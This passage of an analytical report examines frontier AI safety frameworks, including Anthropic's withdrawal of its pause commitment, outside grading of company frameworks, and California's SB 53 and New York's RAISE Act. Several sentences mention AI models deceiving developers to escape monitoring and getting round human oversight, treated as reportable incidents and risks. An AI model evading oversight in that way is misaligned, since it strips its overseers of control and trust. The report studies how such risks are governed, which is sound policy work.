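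Level 5 is a higher standard than the old policy clearly required. For its top threshold on AI research, Anthropic had required at least ASL-4 security, which GovAI equates with RAND's level 4, though Anthropic added that it might need more. Anthropic now recommends roughly level 4 to the industry for the same capability. Karnofsky argues more precisely that protection against state attackers would have meant a pause or a drastic slowdown. That makes the requirement extremely burdensome, but a promise to pause is meant for this situation. In 2023 Anthropic had warned that the higher levels might depend on research breakthroughs, and had promised to pause if it could not comply.

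Anthropic also quickly became much more pessimistic. In May 2025 it wrote in version 2.2 that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it said that the strongest ones might be impossible without collective action. It had never described the ASL-4 safeguards in detail, although in 2023 it had promised to write them before it reached ASL-3. To its credit, it chose not to make compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, which it says it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy.

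### Whether a pause was ever the goal

Karnofsky says that neither he nor the original design relied on companies pausing unilaterally. He thought a small group of developers with a large lead might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but he never had much hope of this. He regarded the first policy as a draft and would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as untouchable.

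METR's 2023 post supports part of this account. METR wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and later edited the post after readers worried that people would take such policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. The post thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language, so he was close to the original thinking. But METR also treated willingness to pause as essential to a good policy. A company can include a pause in its plans without making it the goal, much as a factory has an emergency stop button that it hopes never to press but that its workers expect to work.

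He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". He does not rule out a future pause. He has written a private document about the circumstances that might justify one, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a sound commitment.

Karnofsky also says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, whose opening sentence still contained the public commitment. That version was a minor revision of an older text, and Karnofsky's opinion as one adviser was not company policy. But readers who relied on the commitment in those months could not have known that someone working full-time on the policy wanted the commitment removed.

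### The dispute over trust

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's employees told outsiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an online exchange about the first version of the policy, in which a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says some employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

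Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were and had not said that they would never move. That is a fair account of the question he was answering, but it does little to address the wider complaint. Someone who asks when a company will stop wants to know what it will do, and they learn little from a line that the company can erase. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, or of people who made important decisions because of such promises. The evidence for Habryka's conversations is his own memory, but Hubinger's comments and Anthropic's statement to the British government are in writing.

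Thezvi argues that the damage goes beyond this policy. He recalls that people close to Anthropic once said it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that supporters made major life decisions based on this. Anthropic later built some of the world's most capable models, and its defenders replied that it had never officially promised otherwise. When people later doubted the company, employees pointed to the pause commitment. Thezvi concludes that outsiders should treat Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent and decide for themselves how far to trust its leaders.

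He also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it faced a difficult decision, because he thinks quietly breaking the promise later would have been worse. Habryka goes further, saying Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be odd to do so merely because of an ill-judged promise. The critics therefore agree with Karnofsky more than the tone of the debate suggests. They disagree mainly about whether a company with a good reason for breaking a commitment should still lose trust. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. Habryka replies that people must hold promise-breakers accountable even when they were right to change course, because otherwise promises lose their value.

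Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was trying to work out which firm commitments would achieve most. Habryka answered that nobody can experiment with firm commitments, since a commitment that a company is only trying out is not firm. This is a serious problem for the idea of a "living document". A company learns from revising its policy, but each time it removes a demanding promise, it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the next one.

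Most people learned of the change from the press. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and thezvi says nearly all mainstream coverage described a company abandoning its core safety promise, which he thinks leaves a lot out but is not wrong. A newspaper reader could easily have missed that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and that the promise had been conditional since 2024. But Anthropic had put the promise in its summaries and the condition in a footnote, and journalists repeated what it had emphasised.

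Two GovAI analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, first viewed the new policy rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they consider the practical loss from dropping the promise smaller than others do. Still, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, and they do not expect a candid Risk Report to have the same effect.

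They also find that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its roadmap goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. These steps would have placed little burden on the company and would not have depended on its competitors. They argue that if only governments can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has so far.

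Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. Karnofsky answers that no leading company would have slowed down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so little is lost when one of them admits it. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 suggests he may have been too pessimistic about short pauses, although a security breach had also given OpenAI a reason to stop.

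### From a duty to a freedom

On 2 April 2026, after readers had asked it to clarify some of the new wording, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it would "remain free to" pause the development of its systems whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The company said this had already been true of version 3.0. The addition corrects any impression that Anthropic had decided to continue regardless of the danger, but it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to, because every AI company is free to pause, whether or not it has a safety framework.

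Anthropic revised the policy three more times, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. In November, only nine months after withdrawing the promise to pause, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, one of its most serious. Version 2.2 had a very similar top threshold for such research, and under that version the same finding would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights against theft by states, and to stop or invoke its escape clause if it could not. The announcement is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once such findings no longer had drastic consequences.

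## How independent graders and critics read the frameworks

Anthropic wrote its promise to pause clearly enough that critics could tell when the company withdrew it. Most commitments in the frameworks are vaguer, and several outside groups have tried to establish what they amount to by grading the texts. To do this, each group has to specify exactly what a company would need to write to earn full marks. Those criteria reflect what the group thinks a framework should contain, so groups with different concerns produce different grading schemes.

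### How a sentence becomes a score

The most detailed grading scheme comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and monitoring, and governance.

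SaferAI scores each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers the matter moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means its text is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so readers can identify the specific judgments they disagree with.

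Amazon's framework shows how this works. The company wrote that it tests its models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before release, and that it will test released models again before any major update. To earn full marks for the frequency of its tests, Amazon would have had to give an interval in months, give another in terms of growth in training compute, and justify both. SaferAI gave it 0%. That score then went into a weighted average with four others on how Amazon monitors dangerous capabilities:

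| Criterion | Weight | Amazon's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing as hard as a real attacker would | 30% | 25% | 7.5 |
| Frequency of tests | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Allowing for later improvements to a model | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Outside review of the test methods | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Outside replication of the tests | 15% | 25% | 3.75 |
| Total | 100% | | 12.75, rounded to 13% |

This group of criteria makes up 5% of the overall score. Full marks for frequency would have raised Amazon's total by only 1.25 percentage points, from 18% to about 19%.

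Amazon's zero looks a little harsh. Its framework did mention the matter, and Google DeepMind got 10% for promising "regular" tests, which is hardly more specific. The difference is worth about a tenth of a point overall and changes no company's ranking, but it shows that even a long checklist leaves room for judgement, as SaferAI acknowledges.

A bigger limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% on this criterion for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, even though Anthropic had abandoned its own sixfold safety margin in 2024 because it considered the figure too precise.

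### What the low scores mean

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the study discloses. SaferAI deliberately set a demanding standard and thinks low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the comparisons between companies are more informative than the totals.

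SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where the company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so AI companies could presumably copy them. In risk analysis, the company would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has good methods to copy yet.

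A senior executive dedicated to risk and an internal audit function both separate the people who assess a risk from those who want to launch the product. The median score SaferAI gave the twelve companies for having such an executive was 0%. Only Anthropic scored above 25%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and SaferAI could not tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit.

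Other gaps are in what the companies promise. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them. xAI had said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but changed this to "may notify". Google DeepMind had said it "will" update its safety arguments in light of further testing, but changed this to "may", if it considers an update necessary. It also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversee its framework, though SaferAI's summary of the company still praises it for them. SaferAI lowered scores for these changes but could not tell whether the companies had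 weakened their practice or only their wording, because neither had explained the revisions.

SaferAI concludes from this that the current frameworks are better suited to internal iteration, in which a company improves its own risk management, than to external accountability. The point about external accountability is well supported, in particular because outsiders cannot judge safeguards that a company has not yet specified.

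The first half has less evidence behind it. SaferAI read only the published frameworks, so it did not observe whether anyone inside the companies uses them, and a text that is too vague for a regulator may also be too vague for an engineer. Karnofsky's account of the work on ASL-3 is better evidence that a framework can be useful internally, though it covers only one company. The scores show how much discretion companies have kept, but because the scoring penalises discretion by design, a flexible framework was bound to do badly whether or not its flexibility was worthwhile.

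A good framework does not guarantee that the company will follow it. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

### Why graders disagree

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI had proposed a simpler scheme in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). A grader marks a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, including robustness, compliance and external scrutiny. The three did not grade any companies themselves. SaferAI objects that a word like "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it. That is true, but it also lets an expert give a poor mark to a framework that contains everything on a checklist and still would not work.

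The Future of Life Institute combines the two approaches in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and gave it to a panel of seven experts. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow SaferAI's headings, and SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the panel did its own grading. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the companies answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

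| Company | SaferAI's score | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | Not graded | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Some of the differences arise because the graders looked at different versions. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the panel graded the company after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, and several reviewers counted that withdrawal against it. The last four companies had no framework for SaferAI to grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still avoided an F from the panel, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

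Meta and Google DeepMind change places, and SaferAI's published weights show why. Risk modelling means working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Meta scored 41% on it and Google DeepMind scored 13%. The criterion counts for a tenth of the total, so it gave Meta an advantage of 2.8 points. Meta finished only about one point ahead overall, so Google DeepMind would have ranked higher if the two had tied on risk modelling.

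The panel also praised Meta's threat modelling but objected that Meta keeps some thresholds secret and gives its board no power over releases. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much each point counted.

Graders sometimes disagree even when they apply the same criterion to the same passage. Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute looked for "key control indicators", the levels of protection that a company's safeguards must reach once a model becomes dangerous. Meta's framework limits access to its most dangerous models to "a small number of experts". SaferAI treated this as a required level of security and gave Meta 75%. The Future of Life Institute wrote in a grading sheet for the previous edition of its assessment that Meta had no such indicators.

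The institute did not explain its reading, but it probably treated the rule about access as a safeguard rather than a standard that safeguards must meet. That view has some support in SaferAI's own definition, which requires a measurable threshold and does not automatically count a specific safeguard as one. A zero here would have lowered Meta's score by about 0.6 points, more than half of its lead over Google DeepMind.

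Most people will never see this level of detail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused its coverage of the July index mainly on the overall grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, and on the weakened promises to pause. A letter grade is easy to remember and compare, but it doesn't show a company's wording or the choices graders made in scoring it.

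### What OpenAI's text requires and permits

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used the concept of affordances instead of scores. The concept comes from psychology and design, where affordances are the actions that an object makes possible for a particular person. For example, a football makes a game possible only for someone who can play and has others to play with.

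Applied to a policy, the method sorts each provision by how strongly it pushes someone towards an action or away from it. A text may allow an action, encourage or discourage it, request it, demand it, or refuse it. Only demands and refusals leave no way round. Coggins and colleagues did the sorting separately for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee:

| Provision | Effect |
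|---|---|
| The advisory group reviews test results and recommends safeguards | Requests recommendations from the group |
| Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations | Allows leadership to reject them |
| Leadership can make decisions without the group | Allows leadership to bypass the group, and refuses the group any power to block a decision |
| The board may reverse a decision | Requests that the board step in when necessary |

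The third provision has two entries because it is a permission for executives and a prohibition for members of the advisory group. The prohibition is the only refusal in the analysis, so OpenAI used its firmest language to limit the people who assess risk, not those who decide whether to accept it.

The study's main claim is that the framework guarantees no safety practice, since the chief executive can skip the tests, ignore the advice and release the model. This is a fair reading of who holds authority. The reviewers for the July index also urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group.

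Coggins and colleagues are less persuasive when they find no demands in the framework partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". A statute, like any written rule, is also just a document. Rules bind people because courts, managers or colleagues enforce them, and the study did not systematically examine OpenAI's legal environment.

They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, because in 2025 it dropped that label and attached no extra safeguards to such models. By their own scale, "allows" seems more accurate. They write that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the announcement of its formation, but Altman left the committee in September 2024.

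### Which risks count

Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI prioritizes testing for risks in only three categories, and for only some of the risks in those. The other 21 include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, worse jobs and environmental damage.

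SaferAI assessed the same document and reached almost the opposite result. It gave OpenAI 75% for covering the main risks in the literature, a score that only Google DeepMind equalled, and it cites the MIT catalogue as an example of that literature. But SaferAI's checklist of those risks includes only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so OpenAI lost no marks for leaving out discrimination and privacy.

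Cohere sells AI to businesses, and METR notes that its framework, like NVIDIA's, emphasises risks in particular areas of use instead of dealing only with catastrophes. Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity". SaferAI gave the framework 10% for coverage. Cohere lost most of its marks on other criteria, for example by setting no thresholds, but a company that worries more about discrimination than about self-replicating AI would score badly on coverage however carefully it wrote its framework.

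Critics concerned with present harms think the usual choice of risks leaves out people AI is already hurting. One reviewer for the July index criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of discussion of how companies choose the risks, and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. A single death falls far below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework counts as severe. The Future of Life Institute counts such cases in a separate area called "current harms", where they do not affect a company's grade for its framework.

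OpenAI answers in the framework itself, saying that it tracks only risks that meet five criteria. The company describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack" and deals with other harms elsewhere. For instance, it published tests for bias, hallucinations and disallowed content when it released its o3 and o4-mini models. Coggins and colleagues object to the criteria because a harm can be severe without being measurable, new or sudden.

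OpenAI's framework provides thresholds and safeguard guidelines for tracked risks but not for the others, so it sets no level of bias in a hiring tool, for example, at which OpenAI promises to act. This division makes sense up to a point, since a procedure for preventing biological attacks would suit biased hiring tools poorly. Counting categories also exaggerates the gap, because the 24 categories include AI welfare and competition between developers, and the count doesn't reflect how much harm each one causes.

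### Whether the confidence is justified

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects that safety frameworks imply a confidence no one has justified. When a company ties safeguards to a threshold, it implies that it knows roughly where the danger begins and how to contain it.

SaferAI's results partly support this objection. No company says what probability of a given harm it would accept, and none shows in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk below an acceptable level. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The July index also offers some support. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks earned a B- and a C+, each got only a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

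Some companies are open about the uncertainty. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no acceptable level of risk for them. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of false confidence, but it does less to justify continuing to build more capable models before the company can say how much risk it would accept from them.

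Graders and critics are unusual readers because they have the time and expertise to go through a framework line by line. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Anna Kawakami, Daricia Wilkinson and Alexandra Chouldechova interviewed a wider group, 19 people from government, law and civil society, about documents such as model cards. The interviews predate the current frameworks, but the documents raise a similar problem because companies first designed them for their own staff and regulators have begun to rely on them.

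The participants thought the documents were valuable, but many feared that over time the documents could shift power towards the companies and make it harder for outsiders to protect the people whom AI systems affect. They wanted oversight to be more collaborative and to start before harm occurs. Grading does little to meet that need, because SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can judge a framework only after a company has written it, and the company is free to ignore the result.

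## How the frameworks entered the law

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Governments went from asking for frameworks to requiring them in less than two years. They could move that fast because companies had already invented these documents and lawmakers left most of the wording to them.

### Four sets of rules

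Governments first obtained a joint promise from companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not do so, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and the six signatories that METR lists as still having no framework have faced no penalty under them.

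The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that shows companies one way to meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signatories must write a framework with measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier and criteria for deciding how much risk to accept. METR (2025) published an example of such a framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the code.

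California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require a framework by statute. The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
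| What it must contain | Thresholds for intolerable risk and plans to stay below them | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier and criteria for accepting risk | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
| Must the company follow it? | Only by its own promise | Signatories commit to it, and the Act binds every company it covers | Yes | Yes |
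| How it may change | The company decides | The company updates it and informs the EU's AI Office | The company decides, but must publish any material change with reasons within 30 days | As in California |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | The European Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general, alongside a new state office |
| Highest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
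| Status | Voluntary | Duties from August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 under the Act's timetable | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The European penalty is far larger than the American ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while California could recover at most $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company SB 53 covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the penalty.

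### How SB 53 makes a company's words binding

California's lawmakers first tried to set more of the standards themselves. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state board for frontier models, required outside audits, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then asked experts for advice, and SB 53 adopted some of their recommendations.

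The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written shortly before the new bill became law, describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". It also lists changes lawmakers had made to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies report confidentially to the state, rather than publicly, on the risks of models used only internally.

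In the opening findings of the enacted law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks "an industry best practice", but adds that not all of them report enough. This is good evidence that the frameworks served as a testbed for legislation, as Karnofsky had hoped.

The law works in several steps. A large developer must first publish a framework that describes how it approaches each of these matters:

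- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards when its assessments call for them
- reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing the weights of unreleased models
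- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure its staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets round human oversight

The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, but once it has published them, breaking them is as much a violation as publishing nothing. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It can include this summary in the system card. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the civil penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

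This arrangement avoids a problem Anthropic had with its own policy, whose fixed tests soon went out of date. Those tests would have been harder to replace if a legislature had written them into a statute. But the arrangement also lets a company define the conduct for which the state can penalise it, and redefine that conduct later without official approval. The company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification, so it could apparently relax a rule, launch a model and explain the change afterwards. SB 53 does not prevent the kind of mid-decision change that worried thezvi.

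Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". The claim is accurate only with that last word, because companies can still abandon them openly. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published the new text with its reasons. SB 53 would have required little more even if the promise had been in the document that the law enforces.

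### Whether the law rewards vague drafting

Suppose two companies each let five months pass between tests of their models. The first promised in its framework to test every three months, so it has broken the law, but the second promised to test "regularly" and probably has not. Only the first risks a penalty, even though it told the public more clearly what it would do, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to use the vaguer wording.

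The rules on content offer limited protection against this. A developer that leaves out one of the ten topics could be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document, but it is less clear whether a thin answer would count as a failure. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could comply by admitting that it does very little.

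OpenAI's compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, is an example of careful drafting. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" on outside assessment, so it could consult nobody and still comply. As an example of past caution, it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", which is close to the wording of its voluntary framework and no more exact.

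The firmer promises in OpenAI's framework mostly concern procedure. The company will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An attorney general could easily check whether OpenAI had met these deadlines, but a company can meet all of them and still accept too much risk.

The ban on misleading statements gives the state more grounds for enforcement. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone is not a defence. If a company barely tested its safeguards and then announced that it had sufficiently minimised a risk, a court could find the statement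 unreasonable, however loosely the company had worded its framework.

SB 53 therefore partly passes the test of settlement, since a court can reject a company's interpretation of its own text. But getting a case to court is difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

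The whistleblower rules have some force. A company may not punish staff for telling the attorney general about a violation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The rules don't protect other staff, and lawmakers dropped contractors from them late in the process. Companies must also keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help an investigator who already knew what to look for.

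The worry about vague drafting is therefore justified for the most important promises, which concern how much danger a company will accept. The law is easier to enforce against a missed deadline, a missing document or a lie. It also gives companies some influence over what counts as adequate, because one of the ten topics is how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which they help to establish. Edelman found that employers gained similar influence over civil rights law.

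European law may partly offset the incentive to be vague in California. OpenAI uses the same compliance framework for the EU and California, so the text California can enforce includes the risk tiers OpenAI needed for the EU code. The effect is modest so far. OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers measurable but defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets", and it has not yet set any tiers for harmful manipulation.

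### New York's additions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained in a memorandum that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers responded by bringing the act into line with California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also describes. The amendments clarified which companies the act covers but left the specific safety standards to the companies.

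The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026.

New York still changed California's wording in a way that could matter. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A company can approach a problem without doing much about it, but it is harder to describe in detail how it handles the problem without naming procedures. New York's attorney general could therefore argue that a vague framework is itself a violation, an argument that would be weaker in California.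 No court has interpreted the phrase, because the act does not take effect until January 2027.

The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting the risks of internal use, while New York requires reports every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The act requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has happened, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt, but both states also count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

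Large developers must file a statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not model safety, so the system registers developers but does not license them.

The office may matter most because it can make rules. It can require more reporting and publication, and ask companies to send it their frameworks. With this power it could gradually turn ten loosely defined topics into a standard form, much as Star expected administrators to do with boundary objects. In September the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act may not give the state that power. Its rulemaking clause allows rules to implement the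 law and mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, but an order to build a particular safeguard would go further than either.

The state is still setting up enforcement. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

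### One company, two documents

SB 53 does not require a company to use its existing framework, and both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a new one. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect.

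The second and third tiers for biological weapons in OpenAI's compliance framework closely match the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. An engineer could run one set of tests for both frameworks, and the results would mean much the same in each.

The documents differ more in what OpenAI must do about the finding. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework does not contain this promise. It has a general rule that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, after allowing for safety margins.

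OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the compliance framework, while changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says it will keep the compliance framework up to date with its policies under the two laws, but revising one document does not automatically change the other. This matters in practice because OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

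Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy also differ in the risks they cover. Anthropic lists cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats among the framework's subjects, but the policy has no separate capability threshold for any of them. The policy does have a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic did not list as a separate category when it announced the framework. The threshold that the company told US securities regulators it had met in November 2026 is therefore part of the voluntary policy.

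### What counts as a catastrophe

As both companies acknowledge, their voluntary texts may also define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning", while the statutes give figures, and the definitions are far apart:

| Text | What counts as catastrophic or severe |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
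| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

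OpenAI's summary of the legal figure mentions deaths but omits serious injuries, which the statutes count equally. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody could meet the legal definition. OpenAI's definition may still cover it, because the company gives its figures only as examples of severe harm.

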